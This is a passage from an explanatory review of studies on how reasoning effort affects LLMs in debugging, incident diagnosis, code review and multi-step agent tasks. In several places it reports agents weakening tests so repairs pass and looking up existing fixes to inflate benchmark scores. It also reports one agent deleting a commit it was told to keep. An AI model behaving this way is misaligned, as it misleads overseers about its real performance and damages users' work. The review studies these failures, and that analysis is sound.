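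GPT-5 gained almost nothing, but Liu and colleagues could only change its effort level, not turn thinking off, so their "non-reasoning" GPT-5 was probably already writing reasoning traces. It also had only 36 bugs left to fix.

Response time may matter more than price, because a programmer can wait for a two-minute request but has to run an hour-long one in the background. A request took one to three minutes with thinking off, about 30 minutes for GPT-5 at high effort, and 40 to 60 minutes for the DeepSeek models with thinking on.

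### Checking the patch

The traces in these studies contain little checking. It made up under 5% of bug-fixing segments in Huang and colleagues' sample and appeared in about one trace in eight in Chen and colleagues'. Even with more checking, a model can't be sure how code will behave just by reading it, so running the patch is more reliable.

Chen and colleagues found that showing a model the result of its failed attempt worked better than letting it try again from scratch. The first round of feedback helped the most.

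Passing a test doesn't prove that a repair is right, especially when the model is editing the test, because it could delete the line that fails. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to look for repairs of this kind, inspected about 380 repairs by hand, and found that seven had weakened the test.

Latitude, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents, ran the clearest experiment on whether tests can replace effort. It was responding to a Reddit post that argued Claude Opus 5 gets worse at coding above high effort. Part of the post's evidence came from FrontierCode, a benchmark that fails any patch a project's maintainers would block. Opus 5 scored 44.4% on it at xhigh effort and 43.3% at max, a drop that FrontierCode's developer attributed to unrequested refactoring.

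Latitude dismisses the 1.1-point gap as noise from a single run. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, each score is an average of five runs, but the gap is still small.

Before running its own experiment, Latitude published a prediction that results would peak at a middle effort level and then fall. In one condition, the agent could run the failing tests as often as it liked. It worked on six bugs that involved several files, three times at each level. In the other, Latitude removed the tests, and the agent had to submit a fix for one bug without running it. It made 13 attempts at each level.

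| Effort | Solved with tests available | Solved with tests hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 |
| Medium | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 |
| High | 18 of 18 | 1 of 13 |
| Xhigh | 18 of 18 | 3 of 13 |
| Max | 18 of 18 | 8 of 13 |

The prediction was wrong in both conditions. With tests available, effort didn't change the result, but raising it from low to max increased the cost of a solved bug from 13 to 24 cents and the median time from 22 to 50 seconds. With tests hidden, the upward trend is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.000018), although the difference between xhigh and max could be (p = 0.11).

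An attempt without tests cost 7.5 cents at low effort and 38.6 cents at max. Max effort without tests cost about 63 cents per solved bug, five times as much as low effort with tests. When tests are available, they can therefore substitute for effort, and here they were both cheaper and more reliable.

### The `once()` bug

The hidden-test results all come from one bug, in JavaScript code that handles events. An event bus keeps a list of functions, called handlers, for each event, and calls them when the event occurs. The `once()` function is supposed to make a handler run only the first time. This simplified version, which is not Latitude's code, has the same kind of fault:

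```javascript
function once(bus, event, handler) {
  const off = bus.subscribe(event, (data) => {
    handler(data);
    off();
  });
}
```

The handler runs before `off()` removes it from the list, so if the handler triggers the same event while running, it runs a second time.

The correct fix is a small guard inside `once()`. A variable records that the handler has started, and any later call returns immediately. Latitude's version does this in five lines and changes nothing else.

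The event bus copies its list of handlers before calling them, so a handler that has just been removed can still run from the copy. This behavior is deliberate but easy to mistake for a bug. In the failed runs, the model generally diagnosed the repeated call correctly, then rewrote the bus to track removed handlers. This changed the return value of the bus's `emit` function, which the hidden tests check.

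The successful runs at max effort went back to `once()`, added the guard and did not change the bus. More effort helped the model limit its changes, the opposite of what FrontierCode's developer reported. Latitude suspects the reason is its prompt, which included the instruction "Change as little as possible" and warned against unrelated edits. Higher effort may make the model follow such instructions more closely, but Latitude had not yet tested this.

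At the max setting, using more tokens did not always help. Failed runs used a median of 10,535 output tokens, and successful ones used 8,282. The longest run used 21,271 tokens over more than ten minutes and failed. With only 13 runs, this is at most weak evidence of overthinking.

One bug is a very narrow basis for a general rule. Latitude chose this one because it was the only task in its set on which models had performed differently, and it says every model solves the others. For most bugs of this difficulty, effort might make little difference even without tests.

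The tests let the agent discover that a fix had failed, but they also showed what `emit` was supposed to return. An agent without them had to guess that this value mattered. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of checking from the benefit of a clearer specification. Latitude also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that agents need feedback, though it has published its code, tasks and raw results.

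Tests can only partly replace reasoning. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the DeepSeek models saw failing tests in every round of direct answering and still left more than half of the bugs unfixed. With reasoning, V3.2 then fixed 47% of the remaining bugs and V4-Pro fixed 67%. A test can reject a bad patch, but the model still has to write a good one. Opus 5 did so at low effort on all six of Latitude's bugs, whereas the DeepSeek models often needed to reason first.

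## Incident diagnosis, code review and physical faults

In most debugging experiments, the model starts with a failing test or the faulty function. An engineer dealing with an outage, reviewing a colleague's change or diagnosing a noisy bearing has to infer the cause from indirect signs, often with no quick way to check the answer.

### Five microservice incidents

Large web services often consist of many microservices, small programs that call one another over a network. A fault in one can show up as errors in another. *Compositional Investigation*, which Dhatri C and Yashwanth presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tests whether agents can diagnose and repair such faults.

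The task requires an agent to gather evidence, connect events in different services, locate the faulty code and edit it. Suppose a shop's checkout fails because its pricing service sends a price without a currency. The agent has to collect the log entries, match the failed checkout to the right request in the pricing service, find the code that builds the reply, and fix it. A program then replays the incident to check whether the patch works, and the agent gets no credit for a convincing explanation alone.

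Three models with reasoning each repaired all five incidents, and three without it each repaired one. The fairest comparison is within one base model, Grok 4.1 Fast, which repaired all five with reasoning and one without it.

Most of the failed runs never finished. Dhatri C and Yashwanth conclude that reasoning helps the agent settle on an intermediate conclusion and move to the next stage. This is plausible, since an agent that never decides which service is at fault can keep reading logs indefinitely. It also fits Tamoyan and colleagues' tests on locating bugs, where one non-thinking model rarely finished with a valid answer. But another non-thinking model did well, so agents can finish long searches without a reasoning trace. A harness that makes the agent name a suspect after a fixed number of steps might provide some of the same benefit.

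With only five incidents, the scores are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 100% for five out of five, and from 1% to 72% for one out of five. Grok's two modes differed on four incidents, all in the same direction, which would happen one time in eight if the modes were equally good. The other models show the same split, but on the same incidents, so their results add little evidence about other kinds of fault. *Executable Ground Truth*, also by Dhatri C and Yashwanth, reports identical counts and is apparently a second account of the same experiment.

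### Ninety incidents at higher effort

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests fault diagnosis on 90 incidents from eight public datasets. The model gets measurements, logs, system events and records of calls between services, from both the incident and a normal period before it. It has to name the faulty component but doesn't have to repair it. The main score is the share of incidents for which its first answer is right, and random guessing scores 5.5%.

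They gave the models two simple harnesses. One lets the model query the data in SQL, a database language, and the other is Codex, in which the model writes its own analysis code. These are results from single runs:

| Model and effort | Harness | First answer correct | Time per incident | Cost per incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, medium | Codex | 68.9% | 69 s | 0.9¢ |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, medium | SQL | 85.6% | 45 s | 8¢ |
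| GPT-6.1 Sol, medium | Codex | 86.7% | 105 s | 15¢ |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, xhigh | Codex | 88.9% | 277 s | 26¢ |

In Codex, Sol correctly diagnosed two more of the 90 incidents at xhigh effort than at medium, at a cost of about $5 per additional incident. That gain is uncertain, because three runs at medium ranged from 86.7% to 87.8%. Luna gained between two and four points from medium to max effort, while its three medium runs in Codex ranged from 62% to 76%. Switching from Luna to Sol at medium effort raised the score by 14 to 18 points.

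Luna spent most of the extra effort on more searching. With the SQL harness, it took a median of 52 actions per incident at max effort, up from 30 at medium, and didn't look at the faulty component until step 22, compared with step 17 at medium. Sol at medium took 25 actions and reached the faulty component by step 14. Bi and colleagues conclude that a larger budget leads to more exploration, while a stronger model directs its search better.

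This doesn't contradict the result on five incidents, because no run in the larger study had reasoning turned off. OpenAI lets users turn it off on Luna, but the lowest setting Bi and colleagues tested was medium. Some reasoning may be essential to keep an investigation going, while more than medium may add little. The tasks also differ, since naming a component is easier than patching it.

One of the 90 incidents shows why access to evidence matters. In an online shop, a faulty setting left the inventory service with no running programs behind it. The cart service's requests to inventory were refused, so errors appeared in the cart service, while inventory reported none because no requests reached it. The decisive clue was in the cart service's logs, where lines about refused connections to inventory rose from 43 before the fault to 609 during it.

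Luna found the cause at medium effort in both harnesses, and also in a single response when software had selected the evidence in advance. But it blamed the cart inside FoA, a published agent that follows fixed procedures, because the procedure FoA selected did not include reading logs. Longer reasoning could hardly have made up for the log message Luna didn't see.

### Evidence that gets lost

*Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* (2026) examined 100 failed diagnoses by a simple agent that reasons between tool calls. In 57 of them, the agent stopped before it reached the true cause. In 35, it listed the true cause but ranked another one higher, and in 8, it found clear evidence of the true cause but left that cause out of its final answer.

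Longer reasoning might solve some of the 57 investigations that stopped too early. It is less clear that it would help with the other 43, where the agent had already seen signs of the cause but irrelevant evidence crowded them out. Some of the 57 may also have been unsolvable. The failures come from a 2022 competition dataset on which every method in Bi and colleagues' study did worst. Bi and colleagues used six incidents from it and attributed three of the failures to the data, including a fault that left almost no sign.

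Bi and colleagues saw the same problem with faults in the machines that services run on. The agents mentioned the faulty machine in 85 to 90% of runs, but they mostly failed to rule out a program running on it and blamed that program instead.

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) studied failures like these in 48,000 runs. According to the University of Waterloo's project summary, *LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis*, the runs used six open models, and a judge model sorted the reasoning failures in a sample of over 3,000 runs into 16 types. Unlike accuracy alone, counting each type with thinking on and off would show which failures reasoning prevents.

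### Reviewing code for unreported bugs

A code reviewer doesn't know in advance whether the code has a bug. In an early test of the two modes, *Claude Sonnet 3.7 vs Sonnet 3.7 Thinking* (2025), Gupta planted one bug in each of 210 programs, 42 in each of five languages. Gupta, who works on an AI code reviewer at Greptile, chose realistic bugs that automated tests and human reviewers could easily miss.

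Claude 3.7 Sonnet found 17 of the bugs (8%) with thinking off and 23 (11%) with it on. The 23 were the same 17 plus six more. Six differences in the same direction would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so the gain is probably real, if small. One of the six was in a Go smart-home program that could send out a device's status while another part of the program was still changing it.

All six extra bugs were in Ruby, Go and Rust programs. Thinking made no difference in Python and TypeScript. Gupta suggests that models have seen far more code in those two languages and can recognise their bugs without reasoning. That may be true, but the advantage in Ruby, which Gupta describes as by far the largest, can't be more than about four bugs.

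Gupta didn't count false alarms, and a reviewer that raises many of them wastes programmers' time. The usual measures separate the two:

- precision = real bugs reported / everything reported
- recall = real bugs reported / all real bugs

Testers often combine precision and recall in a single score, F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which can hide differences in either one. Suppose thinking mode had raised 50 false alarms along with the 23 real bugs it found, and direct mode 10 along with its 17. Thinking mode would have the higher F1, 0.16 compared with 0.14, but many programmers would prefer direct mode because its precision would be 63%, compared with 32%.

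*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that current models often reject correct code when asked whether it meets its written requirements. More detailed prompts could increase these false alarms by encouraging the model to look for faults. Longer reasoning might have a similar effect, but the experiment did not vary the thinking mode.

Other models report too little. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested reviews over several rounds of comments and changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had fairly balanced precision and recall, while Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2 reported defects cautiously and missed many. More reasoning might therefore help one model find additional bugs and lead another to report bugs that don't exist. A team that follows OpenAI's advice to use xhigh effort for code review should test that setting on both correct and faulty changes.

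### Bearings and a chemical plant

Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, compared low and high effort on physical faults. In the first test, models had to decide from each of 72 bearing vibration samples whether the inner ring, the outer ring, a ball or nothing was damaged. Average accuracy across five models rose from 43% at low effort to 46% at high effort, and guessing would score 25%. No single model's gain was statistically reliable, but with so few samples the test could easily have missed a moderate gain. For Claude Opus 5.5, the interval runs from a loss of 5.5 points to a gain of 17.1.

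The second test used 150 runs of a simulated chemical plant, each either normal or with one of five faults. The model read a summary of 52 measurements and settings and had to name the fault:

| Model | Low effort | High effort | Median reasoning tokens at high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.3% | 82.7% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.1% | 73.8% | 1,092 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.7% | 62.7% | 90.5 |
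| Kimi K3 | 62.7% | 63.3% | 478.5 |

The average gain was 5.2 points, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 8.2, and nearly all of it came from Gemini and GLM-5.3. High effort also had a larger output limit (4,096 tokens instead of 512), which may explain some of the gain.

A simple statistical classifier trained on earlier runs of the plant scored 83.3%. Every model scored lower, even at high effort. Kim chose this classifier partly because it made enough mistakes to study, so it wasn't an especially strong baseline.

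Kim then gave the models the classifier's diagnosis. When a model had been wrong on its own and the classifier was right, the model still answered wrongly about half the time, at both effort levels. More reasoning made the models somewhat better at reading the plant data but apparently no better at judging when to rely on the classifier. Operators of a plant that already has a good classifier should therefore check that adding a language model doesn't make diagnoses worse.

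Kim also changed how the bearing data was presented. The basic summary gave the share of vibration energy in broad frequency bands. A more specific version included the frequency at which balls would hit a damaged spot on each part of the bearing. In one sample, damage to the outer ring should produce a peak at 107.3 Hz. The data had a peak at 108.4 Hz, 23.5 times as strong as the background, so diagnosing the fault required little more than matching the two frequencies.

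Models kept more of their correct diagnoses when given the specific summary. When an engineer in the prompt suggested a wrong fault, seven models abandoned 34% of their correct answers with the basic summary and 10% with the specific one, after allowing for random changes between runs. Higher reasoning effort had no reliable effect on how often they did so. As in Chen and colleagues' work on broken tests, better information helped more than extra reasoning.

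### Hidden causes in simulated devices

*CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can work backwards from physical effects to their causes. It simulates 20 devices from mechanics, heat, electromagnetism, sound and optics. The model reads how a device works, sees one image of its interior at the start and one after each of six steps, and has to name every control that someone outside used at each step. A single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Effects can persist, so a change visible after step four may have started at step two.

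Lin and colleagues ran two models at low and high effort on the same 200 questions, ten for each device:

| Model and questions | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, all devices | 59.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, driven pendulums | 40% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, photoelastic load | 70% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, all devices | 15.5% | 8.0% |

Sol's overall gain of 29 questions is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Gemini's loss of 15 is probably also real, though the evidence is weaker (p is about 0.02 if the two runs are treated as independent samples). Lin and colleagues suggest that with more effort a model considers more details in the images, and that any details it misreads cause errors in the rest of its reasoning. The output limit may also have contributed. It was the same at both effort levels, so longer traces were more likely to reach it, and a model that did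 so had to answer in a follow-up call.

The results for individual devices are much less certain. In the photoelastic device, the patterns in a transparent part change with the load on it, but they also change when a polarising filter is turned. The model has to rule out the filter by looking at a reference strip that carries no load. Sol answered two fewer of the ten questions correctly with longer reasoning, which is weak evidence that longer reasoning hurts this kind of comparison. In the main test, a separate run, Sol scored 80% on this device, higher than at either effort level here. The improvement on pendulums, from four correct answers to ten, is harder to attribute to chance.

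Sol's mistakes were concentrated in a few devices. In the main test it answered 83.7% of one-step questions correctly. If errors at each step were independent, it would have answered only about 34% (0.837⁶) of the six-step questions correctly, but it answered 68%. It solved all ten six-step questions for five of the devices and none for two others. If the model consistently misinterprets a device's images or physics, a longer trace probably builds on the same mistake.

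### Linking, ruling out and recognising

The case for reasoning is strongest when the model has to link evidence from several places and act on it, as in the five microservice incidents. Bi and colleagues' tests of NSigma, an older statistical method that looks for the measurement that has risen most unusually, show where such linking is needed. When a component had run short of a resource such as memory, its own measurements usually showed it, and NSigma scored 62%, close to the 65% that Luna achieved in a single response. When the fault was an error, an outage, a wrong setting or a broken connection, the evidence was spread across logs, events and call records. NSigma then scored 15%, while Luna scored 67% in the two agent harnesses. This compares a language model with a statistic, so it doesn't measure the effect of a reasoning trace, but it does identify the incidents where a trace could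 help.

Results are less consistent for ruling out rival causes, although reasoning should help there too, since a trace lets the model check each cause against the evidence. Sol improved greatly on CaveBench, but Gemini got worse, and in Kim's experiment more effort didn't help models choose between their own diagnosis and the classifier's. Higher effort doesn't ensure that a model reads the evidence correctly, which it must do to eliminate a cause.

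Reasoning helps least when the answer depends on recognising something familiar. Outside engineering, for example, *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) tested Qwen3 models on assigning standard codes to tumour diagnoses. Thinking mode was more than 100 times slower but no more accurate, and often less accurate. Sorting error messages into known categories is probably similar.

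One model can recognize the answer to a task that another has to work out. On the chemical plant task, Opus 5.5 typically wrote no reasoning and was right 83% of the time, while Gemini used about 1,100 reasoning tokens and was right 74% of the time. A description of the task is therefore only a rough guide to whether a particular model needs to reason.

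## Reasoning effort in agents that work in many steps

An engineer usually sets the effort level once, and the agent applies it at every step. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) describes a loop in which the model writes some reasoning before each round of tool calls, so a task with 20 steps can contain 20 reasoning traces.

Effort also changes how much an agent plans, how many steps it takes, how often it checks its work and when it stops. Each extra step may catch a mistake, but it costs money and gives the agent another chance to change something it should have left alone.

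### How much agents rely on their traces

In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) deleted some or all of the reasoning an agent wrote at each step, and the agent chose its next action from what was left. They used Kimi K3 because its full reasoning traces are visible.

| Reasoning removed | Solved on SWE-bench Verified | Solved on MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 65.0% |
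| Repetition and padding (41% and 46% of the text) | 89.5% | 62.3% |
| All | 73.0% | 56.0% |

The reasoning traces raised scores by 16 percentage points on coding tasks and 9 points on tool use. But over 40% of their text made little or no difference, and the model still solved most of the coding tasks when it had no traces to read.

Reasoning from earlier steps matters less than reasoning in the current step. When Zeng and colleagues removed all the earlier reasoning, the model's choice of next action changed significantly in 25% of the coding steps they sampled and 38% of the tool-use steps. In most steps, the record of tool calls and results was apparently enough for the model to choose much the same action.

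### Eight models at several effort levels

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) is the main study of effort in agents. It covers three GPT-5.6 models (sol, terra and luna, from largest to smallest), Claude Sonnet 5, and four open-weight models: GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. For each model and benchmark, the study varied the effort level and kept the tasks, prompts and harness the same.

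Two of the four benchmarks, AIME 2026 and GPQA, need only a single response. The other two, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Bench Pro, need an agent. The agents attempted the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and a sample of 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, four from each of its 11 projects. To limit the cost, they attempted each task only once per effort level, and the GPT-5.6 models and Sonnet 5 did not run at max.

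More reasoning effort usually raised the overall score on Terminal-Bench. Six of the eight models gained 5.6 to 21.4 points between the lowest level with reasoning and the highest level tested. GLM-5.2 scored 71.9% at both levels. Kimi K3 rose from 77.5% at low effort to 80.9% at high, then fell to 73.0% at max.

### Tasks lost at a higher level

A model's score can rise with more reasoning effort even when there are regressions, which are tasks it solved at a lower effort level but fails at a higher one. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of the 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh, gaining five tasks and losing eight. All eight models lost at least one task between their lowest and highest effort levels.

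With only one run per level, this is weak evidence that more reasoning does harm. If GPT-5.6-sol always solved 63 of the tasks at either level and had a 50% chance on each of the other 26, it would solve 76 on average at both levels. But in any two runs, the second would typically fail six or seven tasks that the first solved, and solve about as many that the first failed. The totals would differ by three or more, as they did here, almost half the time.

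Sun and colleagues looked for tasks that agents lost at higher reasoning effort, using published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks with four runs at each effort level. They counted a task as lost only if at least one run solved it at the lower level and all four failed at the higher one. Even so, all five models in the data lost tasks between every pair of neighbouring levels. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, gained 7 tasks and lost 12 between high and xhigh.

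Even this stricter test doesn't rule out luck. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each run at both effort levels, it has a 59% chance of at least one success in four runs and a 41% chance of none. It would therefore succeed at least once at lower effort and never at higher effort 24% of the time, which would look like a regression. Sun and colleagues conclude that regressions occurred at rates comparable to chance, and they avoid claiming that higher effort makes a model worse at particular tasks.

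The gains from higher reasoning effort on DeepSWE, a set of long, hard tasks, are much too large to be luck. With up to two attempts per task, GPT-5.6-luna, the smallest model, solved 2.8% of the tasks at low effort and 70.6% at xhigh, while GPT-5.6-sol went from 59.6% to 79.9%.

Time limits may also explain some regressions. Terminal-Bench stops an agent when it reaches the task's time limit, which was the same at every effort level. A slower run at xhigh effort could therefore run out of time on a task that the agent finished at high effort.

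Regressions matter to a user who gets only one run, whatever causes them. They are one reason Sun and colleagues favour laddering, which means starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if an external check fails.

### Paying more for the same result

Sun and colleagues measured overspending only on tasks that a model solved at every effort level, where extra effort could not have improved the result. On SWE-Bench Pro, such a task cost an average of $0.27 with GPT-5.6-sol at low effort and $1.24 at xhigh. At xhigh, the agent made almost twice as many model calls (28.4 compared with 14.7), and each call cost about 2.4 times as much.

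Reasoning accounted for only part of the increase. Every call processes the whole history again, so a longer run also raises the cost of input, in this case from $0.17 to $0.60. On Terminal-Bench, costs rose less steeply between the same two levels, by a factor of 2.5 for GPT-5.6-sol and 3.0 for Sonnet 5.

Sun and colleagues say that effort works more like a fixed multiplier than a budget that fits the task's difficulty. Some newer models seem to adjust to difficulty better. In *TuringSpace* (2026), a test on interactive visual puzzles, GPT-6 Astra at medium effort wrote 2.3 times as much reasoning on the hardest quarter of the tasks as on the easiest, while several weaker models wrote about the same amount on both.

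*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 got a perfect score at each of five effort levels when rebuilding part of a business-management system, a task too easy to reveal much about effort. Medium effort took twice as many turns as low and cost $1.85 instead of $1.00. On a second task, all five levels scored 29 out of 31 and failed the same two tests. The identical failures made the researchers suspicious, and they traced both to errors in their own checking software. When every effort level fails in the same way, it is worth checking the tests before paying for more reasoning.

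### When turning reasoning off costs more

Turning reasoning off can make an agent more expensive to run. Sun and colleagues found that on one set of tasks, which GPT-5.6-luna solved at every effort level, running without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much as running at low effort. The agent made 21.5 calls per task instead of 5.4, and its input cost rose from $0.0021 to $0.0258. This increase far exceeded the savings on reasoning tokens.

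A likely explanation is that a model without a trace has to find things out by trying them. If it doesn't work out why a command failed, it may run several variations, and each result makes the next call longer. The same thing happened with Kimi K3 in Zeng and colleagues' tests. On SWE-bench Verified, it wrote about 12 times as many tokens in replies and tool calls with reasoning off as at low effort. Across all four of their benchmarks, low effort used fewer tokens in total and solved slightly more tasks. (Sun and colleagues list Kimi K3 as having no off setting, so the two teams must have controlled it differently.)

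Turning reasoning off sometimes costs less. In one example from Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.6-sol fixed a bug in a library website's code for $0.19 with reasoning off and $1.00 with reasoning effort set to xhigh.

Low effort can also use more tokens per solved task than higher effort. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) gives agents sequences of five tasks in which they must search for the right tools. In one condition, Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort, 9,741 at medium and 11,652 at high. The figure was highest at low effort because the agent also used tokens on tasks it never solved.

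### More checking and more looking up

Higher effort also changes what agents do with their steps. Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label the actions in several hundred runs, and the largest change was in how often the agents checked their own work. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Sonnet 5 solved at both its lowest and highest effort levels, the average number of checking actions rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On tasks it failed at both levels, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5.

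An agent can also check the wrong thing. When asked to remove secrets from a code repository, GLM-5.2 passed at a lower effort level but failed at max effort. At max effort it checked its work more, but it also rewrote the project's history and deleted a commit that the task required it to keep.

Some checking is useful. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that agents were 13 to 87% more likely to succeed in runs where they explicitly verified their results, for example by writing a test. This is a correlation, and part of it may arise because an agent already close to a solution has more to verify.

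Repeating a check that has already passed seems to help less. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, sorted runs by how often the agent verified facts it had already settled. Runs with the most repetition cost 18 times as much as those with none and succeeded about as often. In the most extreme case, an agent ran a passing test suite six more times. Part of the cost gap may come from the harness, because Claude Code cost more and ran more tests than the other harness in the main study.

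Agents look up the answer more often at high effort. SWE-Bench Pro uses real bugs that programmers have already fixed, and its original test environment includes the project's full history. GPT-5.6-sol read the real fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at xhigh. In the library website example, the agent at xhigh had already written its own fix when it found the official one. It replaced its own version with the official fix and confirmed that the two files were identical.

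Sun and colleagues therefore made a corrected version of the benchmark, with the history removed and internet access limited to approved sources of software packages. GPT-5.6-sol still tried to look up the answer online on 68% of tasks at xhigh, compared with 9% at low, but the restrictions blocked it. These are the scores at the lowest level with reasoning and the highest level tested:

| Model | Levels | Original benchmark | Corrected benchmark |
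|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | low, xhigh | 38.6%, 84.1% | 47.7%, 56.8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | low, xhigh | 56.8%, 72.7% | 50.0%, 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | low, xhigh | 61.4%, 77.3% | 59.1%, 59.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | low, xhigh | 54.5%, 79.5% | 56.8%, 50.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | high, max | 65.9%, 70.5% | 54.5%, 43.2% |
| Inkling | low, max | 18.2%, 65.9% | 25.0%, 54.5% |
| Kimi K3 | low, max | 65.9%, 93.2% | 54.5%, 70.5% |
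| DeepSeek V4 Flash | low, max | 59.1%, 84.1% | 54.5%, 72.7% |

Raising the effort from the lowest level to the highest added an average of 26 points on the original benchmark and only 8 on the corrected one. The average score at the lowest level barely changed, from 53% to 50%, while the average at the highest level fell from 78% to 59%. Most of the apparent benefit of effort on the original benchmark therefore seems to have come from finding existing fixes.

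The figures for individual models are much less certain, since one task is worth 2.3 points. The corrected version may also be slightly unfair to high effort, because it blocks legitimate research such as reading documentation online. Like the original version, it also counts a run that cost more than $5 as a failure even if the fix was right, and high-effort runs are more likely to exceed that limit.

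Looking up an existing fix can be a sensible way to handle a real bug, but it won't help with a bug that nobody has fixed before. A team should therefore be careful about choosing an effort level based on benchmark scores that such lookups raise.

### One application, built again and again

The strongest result in favour of higher effort is in Mehta's (2026) *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*. Claude Code repeatedly built the same application from one detailed specification. The application was an online board where a team can post and discuss cards, with live updates and a database. Mehta checked 14 requirements by hand and, when one failed, described the symptom to the agent and let it try again.

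The main comparison used Claude Opus 4.7, with 18 runs at high effort and 18 at xhigh:

| Result | High | Xhigh |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 requirements met on the first try | 5 of 18 (28%) | 16 of 18 (89%) |
| Corrections needed, all runs together | 16 | 3 |
| Average final score, out of 42 | 41.0 | 41.8 |

The median cost was 9 to 29% higher at xhigh effort, depending on which extra tool or prompt the agent had. These figures seem to cover the whole session, including corrections, so they are a fair guide to the cost of a working application. They probably understate how much more the first attempt cost at xhigh.

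The jump from 28% to 89% looks so large partly because a single failure spoils a run. At high effort, there were 16 corrections in 18 runs, so about 94% of the individual requirements worked the first time. At xhigh, about 99% did. If failures were independent, the chance of meeting all 14 requirements would be about 42% (0.94¹⁴) at high effort and about 87% (0.99¹⁴) at xhigh. A small improvement on each requirement can therefore matter a lot to someone who needs the whole application to work.

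Most of the failures at high effort came from installing software packages or from building and running the application in Docker, which bundles a program with everything it needs. The agent could test its work in its own environment, but Mehta did the final check directly on Windows, where some programs that had worked for the agent failed. The agent had to anticipate these problems without seeing them. In Latitude's experiment with hidden tests, too, effort helped most when the agent couldn't check its fix.

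Giving Opus 4.7 a browser tool for testing the application raised the median cost by 42% at high effort and 68% at xhigh, without improving the functional scores. The tool could only check finished pages, so it couldn't catch a program that failed to build. An external check can replace reasoning effort only if it covers the part that is likely to fail.

Mehta left one group of runs out of the main comparison. These runs, added several weeks later, used a short prompt asking for a polished design. Only one run in six was perfect at each effort level, so xhigh made no difference in this group. When these runs are included, xhigh still raises the share of perfect runs from 25% (6 of 24) to 71% (17 of 24). But the group's results show that a change in the prompt can cancel the benefit of higher effort.

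The study also used only one task, one human grader and one model for the effort comparison. It is good evidence that more reasoning effort can make a complex build more reliable, but the size of the gain may be quite different on other projects.

### Earlier warnings about more reasoning

Kapoor and colleagues compared two effort levels on four models from 2025 for their leaderboard, using nine benchmarks that covered coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Accuracy was equal or lower at the higher effort level in 21 of 36 comparisons. Their abstract says that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, and Sun and colleagues repeat this, although the figure of 21 counts ties as well as reductions. The leaderboard is often cited as evidence that reasoning harms agents.

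If effort had no effect, we would still expect at least half the comparisons to be equal or lower, so 21 of 36 is little evidence of harm. "High" effort was also quite low by current standards. For the three Claude models, it meant a thinking budget of 4,096 tokens, compared with no reasoning. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the paper's companion website, has paused adding new models, so these results are unlikely to be updated there.

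An even older warning comes from Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*. Overthinking usually means further reasoning that adds cost without improving the result, or makes it worse. Cuadron and colleagues gave it a narrower meaning for agents, which is relying on internal reasoning instead of getting information from the environment. They describe three forms of it:

- The agent keeps planning and hardly acts.
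- It issues several dependent actions at once without waiting for the first result.
- It gives up, or declares success, because of what it expects to happen and not what it has observed.

A judge model scored thousands of runs on SWE-bench Verified from 0 to 10 for overthinking. Models with higher scores fixed fewer bugs, and reasoning models averaged 3.5, compared with 2.2 for other models. But hard tasks could cause both overthinking and failure, so the correlation doesn't prove that overthinking made the models fail.

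The paper's one direct test of effort gave the opposite result. OpenAI's o1 fixed 29.1% of bugs at high effort and 21.0% at low effort, and it overthought slightly less at high effort, with an average score of 2.43 compared with 2.77. (The text gives the difference as 35%, but these averages differ by only 14%.) When o1 could call tools in its native format instead of writing commands as text, it fixed 47.7% of bugs at high effort, and its overthinking score fell to 1.05. Much of the problem may therefore have come from the way o1 had to call its tools.

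Current models can still overthink in this sense. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) found that high effort raised the overall scores of five models by 2.7 to 5.7 points but lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. Some of the paper's tasks test whether an agent notices a problem in a shared workspace that nobody has been asked to fix. On 28 of these, Kimi passed 52% of runs at its default effort and 27% at high. At high effort it wrote 26% more text but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89, so it read less of the workspace and missed the problem more often.

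### Where the gains stop

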